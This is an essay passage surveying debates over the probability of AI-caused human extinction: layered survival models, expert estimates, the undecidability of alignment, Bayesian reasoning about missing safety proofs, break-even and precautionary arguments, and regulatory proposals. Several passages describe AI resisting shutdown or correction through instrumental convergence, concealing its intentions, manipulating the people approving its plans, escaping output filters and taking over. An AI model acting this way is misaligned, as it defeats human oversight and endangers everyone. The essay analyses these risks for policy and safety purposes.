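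Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. Extremely powerful AI then has at least a 20% chance of appearing, so P(doom) stays under 5% only if there is at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work. They consider this a strong commitment for an optimist, given the problems with both layers.

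Protection of 75% is less demanding than it sounds, because two layers that each have a 50% chance of working provide it. Someone who gives each of the four layers a 70% chance gets a P(doom) of 0.8%, well below 5%. The paper's argument is convincing against people who are sure AI is harmless, but its lower limit of 5% depends on giving each layer, on average, no more than about a 53% chance.

The same arithmetic makes near-certainty of doom hard to defend. A P(doom) of 99.99% would require the four layers to have an average chance of success of only about one in 40,000 each. Even the pessimist, who expects each layer to fail nine times out of ten, gives humanity about a one-in-three chance of surviving.

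### Missing routes to survival

The calculation assumes that there are only four ways to survive. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that if the list leaves out a way to survive, the method gives only an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Dung's main example is a world with many superhuman AIs, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Humans may be safe from one another for a similar reason, since no single person can destroy humanity and large groups would struggle to coordinate to do it.

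One could add a fifth layer for "everything else", but Dung argues that people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung instead suggests combining the method with the traditional one, which adds up the probabilities of specific ways AI could destroy humanity. The traditional method gives a lower bound, because it may leave out some dangers. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

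Cappelen and colleagues accept that their result is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons to stay away, such as illness or a better party. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it. They are also willing to count a world of many AIs as a fifth way to survive, though they warn that the AIs might fight, or that hostile ones might kill everyone before friendly ones could stop them.

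The analogy is not very reassuring, because we know why people skip parties but have no experience with superhuman AI. Still, a few overlooked routes to survival wouldn't make the risk negligible. To bring the moderate optimist's 6.25% down to 1%, they would have to save humanity in 84% of the cases in which all four layers fail.

### Conflict without destruction

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects to the step from conflict with AI to the destruction of humanity. Nations have long-term goals, favor their own people and often come into conflict with others, but this doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Anyone who predicted that would need to describe a mechanism, such as a nuclear war and the leaders who might start one. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues give no comparable account of how conflict with AI would end in destruction.

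Svarc makes a similar point about instrumental convergence, the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so very different AIs would tend to seek them. A father needs some power and money to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always want more. Predicting destruction requires the much stronger claim that, for many plausible goals, an AI's best option is to seek power even if this destroys humanity.

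In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. They say they wanted to show that alignment was less likely to succeed, not that it would fail. They also point out that nations deter one another because they can do one another serious damage, whereas people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that, over thousands of years, nations might well cause a catastrophe too.

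The point about deterrence is a good one, but it shows only that AI could destroy humanity with little harm to itself. Whether AI would want to is still open, and the answer greatly affects P(doom). If the moderate optimist's confidence in alignment rises from 50% to 90%, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 1.25%.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the layers depend on one another more than a simple calculation implies. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, but that works only if the other AI is aligned. If oversight is split equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, oversight's chance of success after alignment fails drops from 50% to 25%, and P(doom) rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which depends on a ban, raises P(doom) to about 10.4%.

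The formula already allows for this dependence, because each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. Grossi argues that people may forget this when they choose the numbers. Starting from 50% for everything one knows nothing about is also risky, because the answer depends on how one divides up the question. The same rule gives a P(doom) of 25% when applied to the paper's two original premises instead of its four layers.

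Grossi makes a similar criticism of adding a layer for unknown routes to survival. Giving this layer a 50% chance halves P(doom) to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate routes with a 50% chance each, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Grossi calls this state-space uncertainty, meaning that people don't know all the relevant possibilities, and concludes that they may be unable to give P(doom) even a definite range.

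People may also be unsure what their own choices would lead to, which Grossi calls option uncertainty. For instance, a failed attempt to ban AI could make oversight harder. If research funding dried up but AI kept improving itself, people might understand a powerful system less well than if they had never tried a ban. The four-layer model treats the ban as a layer that either works or doesn't, so it can easily leave out the harm done by a failed attempt. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), raises the further problem of risks that build up gradually.

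Overlooking routes to survival makes the risk estimate too high, while overlooking dependence between the layers makes it too low. These criticisms are therefore a good reason to distrust precise figures, including very low ones.

### Recent estimates by experts

Experts disagree about as widely as the characters in the table. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero. It also cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10%.

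Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could simply turn off any that misbehaved, and that others were overstating the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. Those who worried least tended to know least about AI safety research. Only about 10% of those Field contacted responded, so the sample may not be typical of people who work in AI.

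The clusters help to explain why estimates of P(doom) differ so much. People who are optimistic about alignment tend to be optimistic about oversight too, and multiplying the probabilities for each layer drives people's estimates further apart. The differences would partly cancel out if optimism about alignment often went with pessimism about oversight.

Some people close to the technology have recently become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano didn't put a number on the risk.

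Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. After a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 over the risk of extinction, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger judged the risk from current models to be low. According to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, the worry is about AI repeatedly improving itself into a superintelligence that nobody yet knows how to align.

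These two judgments are compatible if the annual risk is low now and rises later in the decade. A 10% risk over ten years averages about 1% a year, and at that constant rate the total would reach 65% over a century. But if most of the danger comes from the arrival of superintelligence, and humanity survives that safely, the risk could then fall sharply and the total might not be much above 10%. Hubinger's estimate for the decade is consistent with either case.

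## The view that the inference does not follow

Many people who worry about AI still deny that the lack of a proof makes catastrophe likely. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the usual argument that AI will cause extinction. Grace concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, but couldn't see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely".

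### Designers choose what they build

Rice's theorem is about procedures that must work on every program, but a company that builds an AI can choose the program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, call an AI aligned if a "judge function", a program that marks each output as acceptable or not, would accept everything the AI produces. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned in this sense, but "the keyword here is arbitrary". Designers can build as many aligned systems as they like by starting with a few parts that they have proved to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment.

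For example, an ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could check its output for every possible input, but an input of just 100 bits has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values. Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge function on each output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless stock reply. The system then never produces anything the judge would reject, even if nobody understands the network inside it.

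The hard part is writing the judge. It is easy to require that a network's estimate of the chance that a photo shows a cat be between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write a program that rejects every message that would contribute to a disaster. Agents are harder still, because they produce many outputs in a row, and a judge that checks each one separately may miss their combined effect. An agent may also never stop. Melo and colleagues propose forcing it to halt after a set number of steps, but they note that this makes its alignment decidable without making it aligned.

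Chip engineers can't reason about an entire chip, so they prove only that its key functions are correct, according to IMA's *Predicting Performance*, an article on the mathematics of chip design.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* replies to Melo and colleagues that a general AI would keep rewriting itself. Even if people could certify the current version, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will still be safe. The paper concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can be given a lasting certification, and that such a system is no longer general.

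However, the proof assumes that the rewriting process turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Designers could choose a process that never does this, such as one that puts the same filter around every new version. The AI behind the filter could keep changing forever, and the guarantee would hold as long as the AI couldn't remove the filter. Such restrictions do make an AI less general under the paper's definition, which requires that a general AI be able to rewrite itself without limit. But an AI without that freedom might still be able to cure diseases or run a company.

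A bigger problem is that the companies building the most capable models aren't designing them so that their safety can be proved. This doesn't show that safe AI is impossible. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that a claim of impossibility covers every mind anyone could design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

### What people trust without a proof

Nobody has proved that widely used products such as Windows and aspirin are safe. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Neither drug had a safety proof, so doctors couldn't have used the lack of one to decide which to avoid, and they learned which was dangerous from what happened to patients.

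People learn most failure rates from past cases. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of car insurers, who estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data the insurer uses, but that is accurate enough for setting a price.

Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that AI is a roughly normal science, dangerous in the same way as physics or biology but perhaps more so, and that people should manage its risks in similar ways. Gyges grants that physical controls will work less well, because AI has no equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples. But training a leading model takes so much computing power and electricity that only about five companies do it, so regulators have few places to watch.

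Institutions may be a closer comparison than drugs, because they pursue goals. Grace repeats the standard argument for AI extinction with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and together they can do far more than any individual. The argument points to real problems, but few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. One could object that corporations consist of people, or that they aren't smart or single-minded enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that the argument about AI then depends on these differences and has to include them.

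The best reply from the other side is that AI differs enormously from drugs. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain why an AI might resist correction. By instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal. If it were also far more intelligent than people, it could anticipate and defeat their attempts to regain control. Aspirin has no ability to hide its side effects from regulators or prevent its removal from the market. Thalidomide harmed only some families, and doctors could stop prescribing it.

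Learning from experience works only if people can see the failures, survive them and expect the next ones to be similar. An AI that conceals its intentions could prevent all three. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend. A forecast based on those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would apply to current AI, not to the future systems that people fear.

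This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from aspirin's safety that AI will be safe too. But on this argument, the danger comes from an AI's goals and how much power it has, not from the lack of a safety proof. Windows also lacks a safety proof, and nobody expects it to cause human extinction.

### AI that is not a perfect maximizer

Rohin Shah thought that catastrophe would be plausible without a safety proof if developers had to write down a goal and give it to a perfect maximizer. It would always take the action that scores highest, so it would exploit any mistake in the goal as far as it could. But developers could instead build, for example, an AI that proposes plans and carries out only those that people approve.

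Critics answered that this hides the problem by replacing a system that is easy to analyze with one that is harder to analyze. They argued that to be useful, the first powerful AI would have to stop other people's dangerous projects, which takes long-term planning whatever the AI's design. Even an AI that only sought approval might find ways to manipulate the people giving it. Shah replied in 2019 that the AI systems of the time didn't look like long-term planners, but admitted to having little more to say to someone who expected later systems to be very different. The reply is weaker now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

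Grace's version of the point depends less on what current systems look like. Perfect maximizing would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real system falls short of it, some by a lot. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of "if this, do that" rules. It would do the job reliably without looking for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and nothing would push it to become more single-minded. If maximizers tend to cause damage that their owners didn't want, customers have a reason to buy something milder. Grace also suggested that demand might stay mostly with passive tools. That hasn't held up well, but an agent that works on a task for a week still doesn't have to pursue it at all costs.

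Grace also disputes that an AI's values must match human values exactly. People's values differ, so there is a range that most people could live with, and an AI's values may only need to fall within that range. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one part, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a drawing of a face. A child drawing from memory might leave it off, but AI trained on many photographs almost never does. This comparison assumes that training gives the AI the values it appears to have. Grace accepts that if training produces an AI that only pretends to share people's values, its real values could be almost anything.

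Even an AI with somewhat wrong values needs a reason to seize power. Grace, for example, would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might help a little if it took no effort, but it would be so difficult that the plan is absurd. World domination would presumably be easier for a superintelligence, but nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals, especially goals that an AI could achieve within a week.

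### When a missing proof is evidence

A missing proof can be evidence of danger, just as a missing certificate can be evidence that a mechanic is unqualified. The more often safe systems get proofs, the stronger this evidence is.

Let q be the chance that people would have found a proof if the system were safe. A sound proof of safety can't exist for a dangerous system, so the chance of finding no proof is 1 for a dangerous system and 1 − q for a safe one. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

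odds of danger after finding no proof = odds of danger before ÷ (1 − q)

Suppose engineers have 100 control programs for lifts, of which 20 are dangerous. The programs are simple, so the engineers can prove that 72 of the 80 safe ones (90%) are safe. That leaves 28 programs without a proof, of which 20 are dangerous and 8 are safe. A program without a proof therefore has a 71% chance of being dangerous, up from 20% before anyone looked for a proof.

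Now suppose that 20 of 100 large AI models are again dangerous, but nobody can find a safety proof for any of the 100. The chance that a given model without a proof is dangerous is still 20%, so the lack of a proof is no evidence of danger here. The table shows some cases in between.

| Chance of finding a proof if the system is safe | Safe systems left without a proof, out of 80 | Chance that a system without a proof is dangerous |
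|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20% |
| 5% | 76 | 21% |
| 50% | 40 | 33% |
| 90% | 8 | 71% |

This is a problem for people who argue from impossibility theorems. The more certain they are that nobody could prove an advanced AI safe, the closer q is to zero, and the less they can infer from the lack of a proof for any particular AI. Yampolskiy thinks such proofs are out of reach, so he can't also treat their absence as evidence of danger.

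Learning that a safety proof is impossible can still raise your estimate of the risk if you had thought one was possible. Suppose you saw a 30% chance that developers would prove their AI safe before releasing it, with no risk of disaster if they did and a 20% risk if they didn't. Your overall estimate would be 14%. If you then learned that a proof was impossible, it would rise to 20%, but no higher, because that was already your estimate for an AI without a proof.

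One of Shah's critics had a more interesting reason to think q is high, which is that proofs are a sign of understanding. Programmers who understand sorting well enough to write a good program for it can usually prove that the program works with little extra effort. If making AI safe required understanding it equally well, most safe AI would come with a proof, and the lack of one would be alarming. The critic added that engineers who understand a beam can make it twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number to double to make an AI safer.

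Shah doubted that ideas such as deception can be defined precisely enough for a proof. People might be able to recognize and test for clear cases of deception without being able to prove that an AI will never deceive anyone. Even safe AI would then usually lack a proof. Aspirin and most useful software work well enough without one, which supports Shah's view, but only weakly, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

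None of this shows that the 20% in the example is the right starting point. The right figure could be 1% or 90%, and if q is zero, the lack of a proof doesn't change that figure.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some optimists make the opposite mistake. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody predicted those of fire or the printing press, and that "we should take the plunge". The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of reasoning that the situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain.

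Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody has any idea what it will do, but it would be odd to conclude that it is harmless. Any estimate of risk based on past cases depends on which cases are chosen. Most new things don't kill everybody, and humanity has survived every major invention so far, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander says more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests a risk near 100%.

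Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1% chance doesn't help estimate the danger. The possibilities, such as studying us, buying uranium from us or converting us to their religion, aren't equally likely, and anyone could make the danger look smaller by inventing more harmless ones. A lack of evidence for a danger also doesn't make its probability zero. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

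Alexander's own rule is that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This has the same flaw as the list of a hundred scenarios. Someone who knows nothing about the aliens would have to give 50% to each of "they will kill us", "they will enslave us" and "they will ignore us", which adds up to 150%. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, and instead estimated a 33% chance of extinction after thinking about the arguments.

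Cowen has a good point about long chains of reasoning. It is easier to imagine destruction in detail than the many small adjustments by which a society copes with a new technology, so people who think about AI catastrophe for a long time may become too pessimistic. That is a reason to doubt a forecast of 99.99%, but not to put the risk near zero.

### Choosing without reliable numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a number to a skeptic in three ways, and none works for AI extinction. Past cases don't help because nothing similar has happened. There is also no reliable theory to calculate from. For asteroids, by contrast, scientists can work out how often large ones hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. The third way is personal judgment,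 which varies widely between people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record of forecasting other events.

A forecaster's good record may not show that their estimates of rare risks are accurate, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing that the other forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

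Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on their blog, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether a good policy shouldn't also work if the risk turns out to be high.

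Governments that refuse to put a number on the risk from AI still have to act, and their choices imply something about that number. Suppose a safety rule would delay new medicines and lead to 8,000 deaths, but would halve the risk of an extinction that would kill eight billion people. Counting only those lives, the rule is worth adopting if the risk is above one in 500,000. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk is lower than that, the rule wouldn't work, or something else matters more than the number of lives. Narayanan and Kapoor use a rough threshold themselves. When the American regulator Lina Khan called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their limit for an optimist near 0.015%.

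They would probably object that the example shows what is wrong with such calculations. If the stakes are large enough, a tiny probability that nobody can check will justify almost anything. The objection is fair, but rejecting the rule also depends on an unchecked guess. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the two sides don't have an equal duty to justify their guesses, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation.

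Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than one number. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. The evidence guarantees only a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six if all the unseen sides have stars. If you assume the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the chance is one in three. Lohn calls the lowest figure Belief and the highest Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

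An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 25% might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest against. Another might give the same figure with almost no evidence, in which case Belief would be 0.1% and Plausibility 99.7%. The lack of a safety proof leaves Plausibility high but adds nothing to Belief.

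## The view that absence of proof is reason enough not to build

People can oppose building advanced AI without thinking that it will probably kill them. If a company wanted to test a new kind of reactor next to a school and couldn't show that it wouldn't explode, parents could reasonably object, even if they thought an explosion was unlikely. Defenders of this view say that an AI catastrophe would be so bad that anyone who wants to build advanced AI must first show that it is safe. Shah separated this normative claim from the forecast of near-certain doom.

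Yampolskiy makes both claims. SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), a press release from his publisher, summarizes his view that nobody should develop AI without proof that it can be controlled. He adds that researchers should show that the control problem is solvable before trying to build a controlled AI.

But he thinks no such proof can exist for a superintelligence, so his condition amounts to a permanent ban. To defend it, he has to argue that humanity should never build a superintelligence, however large the benefits. He is more flexible about other AI, and suggests sorting systems into controllable and uncontrollable ones and considering limited moratoriums and partial bans.

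### The burden of proof

The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) accuses the journal *Nature* of forgetting this principle in an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Institutions often divide the burden of proof unequally when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Criminal courts put more of it on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks so that they miss as few real ones as possible. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price puts the heavier burden on those who dismiss it.

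Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its 1986 launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

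Price thinks AI should be much safer than that, and suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. But it isn't clear what would count as a flight for AI. If companies released 1,000 powerful models a year and each had a one-in-10-million chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about one in 10,000 a year, or 1% over a century.

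Taking a risk seriously is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technology. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction might justify paying some researchers to study it, but not a ban on AI. Price argues mainly for taking the risk seriously, and justifying a ban would take a further argument.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asks for "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He points out that people who aren't worried can't describe a method that demonstrably controls even current general-purpose AI, let alone a superintelligence. If all countries could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI. Because they can't, Bengio calls for safety research, regulation and treaties.

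### A maximum acceptable risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has made the most specific proposals. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. Because "safe" is too vague a requirement, he would start by demanding proofs that a system will never do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people.

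Taken literally, this would keep every current chatbot off the market. In the same statement, Russell writes that the internal workings of large language models are a mystery, and nobody knows how to prove that one will never defame anyone. Russell sees an advantage in such rules because they would push developers to make AI more predictable. But drug regulators approve medicines based on trials, without requiring proofs, and sometimes withdraw them later.

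Russell has said that people would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million per year as reasonable, which is meant to be comparable to the background risk from asteroids. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes this figure from his December 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports a similar argument. Russell says that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". This multiple is consistent with a 10% risk of extinction spread over a century, or about 0.1% a year. If the entire 10% risk fell in one year, AI would be at least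 ten million times too dangerous.

Reports differ on the limit for a nuclear meltdown, and Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives it as one in a million. Either way, Russell's limit for extinction is at most 1,000 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill far more than 1,000 times as many people as most meltdowns. At Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, the expected number of deaths is 80 a year.

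Russell has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. A government could then tolerate frequent small errors by a calendar assistant but set a very strict limit for a virus laboratory.

### The break-even probability

A simple calculation shows how a small probability can be enough to make building a mistake. Let B be the gain if AI succeeds, L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. If not building counts as zero, then:

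expected value of building = (1 − p)B − pL

This is negative when pL is greater than (1 − p)B. Rearranging, building is worse than not building when:

p > B / (B + L)

If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the break-even probability is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

| Loss divided by gain | Building is worse if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 40 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | One in a million |
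| 100,000,000 | One in 100 million |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median was 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for strong forecasters. Both are above 0.1%, so at a ratio of 1,000, even the typical strong forecaster should oppose building.

However, that ratio may be too high. If the loss is the deaths of eight billion people, a ratio of 1,000 means AI's benefits are worth only eight million lives. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If AI saved 200 million lives, the ratio would be 40 and the break-even probability 2.4%. The typical AI expert in the tournament should then still oppose building, but the typical forecaster should support it.

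Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Counting this as a loss makes L much larger and the break-even probability much lower. B grows too, because future people would benefit from AI, but most of them would still benefit if humanity built AI later.

As in Ord and colleagues' formula, p has to include the chance that a reassuring argument is flawed. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is only one in 10,000, but would otherwise put it at 10%, has an overall p of about 1%, ten times the break-even level at a ratio of 1,000. When the loss is very large, the chance of being wrong can matter more than the best guess. Price asks whether those who dismiss the risk have realistically estimated their own chance of error.

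Developers could also delay building AI, rather than build it now or never. If a delay loses benefits worth C, waiting is better than building now when it lowers p by more than C / (B + L). If L is 1,000 times B and the delay loses a tenth of AI's benefits, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.01 percentage points. If L is 40 times B, the reduction has to be more than about 0.24 points. Bengio similarly argues that it may be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" and use the time to learn how to control AI.

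The same arithmetic supports safety work even if it is unlikely to make much difference. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the reasoning of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal and then moved into AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they will save over eight million lives in expectation.

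### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic. You don't believe the promise, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Critics say the argument against building AI works the same way. If a large enough loss makes any probability count, however small, a vivid story about extinction could be used to justify forbidding almost any new technology.

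Price accepts this point as reasonable, and says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. But Price and Bengio reply that estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on an infinite loss, because many smaller disasters would be bad enough.

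This is a good reply if 5% is roughly right. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such figures are guesses, and that a guess doesn't become evidence just because many people make it. Bengio grants that surveys alone aren't enough to drive policy, but considers them an important signal. Someone who rejects the surveys still needs a reason to think the risk is below the break-even level, and the lack of reliable estimates doesn't provide one.

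A demand for proof is much more vulnerable to the objection, because it forbids building AI at any probability of catastrophe above zero. By the break-even formula, this makes sense only if the loss is infinite or the gain is zero. Nobody can prove that never building AI is safe either, since humanity might die out in a pandemic that AI would have stopped. A rule that required proof that a choice wouldn't lead to extinction would therefore forbid both building AI and not building it.

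### The risks of not building

The break-even formula treats not building as harmless. If there is a chance r of an equally bad catastrophe without the project, because of a pandemic, say, or a more reckless developer, building is worse only when:

p > (B + rL) / (B + L)

If the ratio is 1,000 and r is 5%, the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. The decision then depends on how much building adds to the risk people would face anyway.

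AI companies rely heavily on this point. Amodei writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. A company might put the risk at 20% if it leaves the field to its rivals and 15% if it joins them and sets a better example. Under the formula, it should build, even though 15% is about 150 times the original break-even level.

But every company can reason this way. If each thinks itself more careful than the rest, they all build, and the risk may end up higher than if none had. A company's best choice, given what its rivals will do, can therefore be terrible for humanity. So the argument that supports each company continuing to build also supports governments stopping all of them at once.

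Stopping everyone would take a treaty that includes China. Bengio argues that a superintelligence outside human control would be as dangerous to China as to the United States, so both have an interest in preventing one. Verifying a treaty would be difficult because software is easy to hide. But very few companies make the most advanced chips, and governments might require chips that run only approved code. Bengio admits this could fail if someone found a far cheaper way to train AI.

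### Many small steps

Vredenburgh raises a different problem with the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Companies usually build AI in small steps, and each new model may add so little to the risk of extinction that no single decision reaches the threshold at which the principle applies. The threshold is probably vague too, which makes it easy to believe that one more model won't make a difference.

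Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the principle may even require going ahead with each step, because each step has significant benefits and very little risk. The same principle would recommend caution if it were applied to all the steps together, and nothing in it determines which way to apply it. Something similar happened when banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. The reductions seemed harmless because a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, but eventually the whole system became fragile.

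For example, a government might approve any model that adds less than 0.1% to the risk of extinction. If 1,000 models each add an independent 0.005%, it will approve them all, for a total risk of nearly 5%.

Comparing costs and benefits avoids this. If all 1,000 models together bring a gain of B, each brings a thousandth of B on average. With a loss of 1,000 times B, the break-even probability for one model is about one in a million, so a risk of 0.005% is 50 times too high. A government could also set a limit for all AI systems combined and divide it among companies. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take such a broad view, given how they have handled climate change.

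### Proof or adequate evidence

To meet a demand for adequate evidence, developers must show that the risk is below some level, which they could in principle do without a proof. The required level can still be very strict, such as Russell's one in 100 million. Most of the recent proposals to restrict AI demand adequate evidence rather than proof.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Russell and about 800 others signed it, while Altman and Amodei did not, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Scientists can reach a consensus without a proof, as they have about many vaccines. But the statement doesn't specify a maximum acceptable risk, so scientists who agreed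 that the chance of extinction was 1% could still disagree about whether that was safe.

Paul Christiano's position also depends on evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

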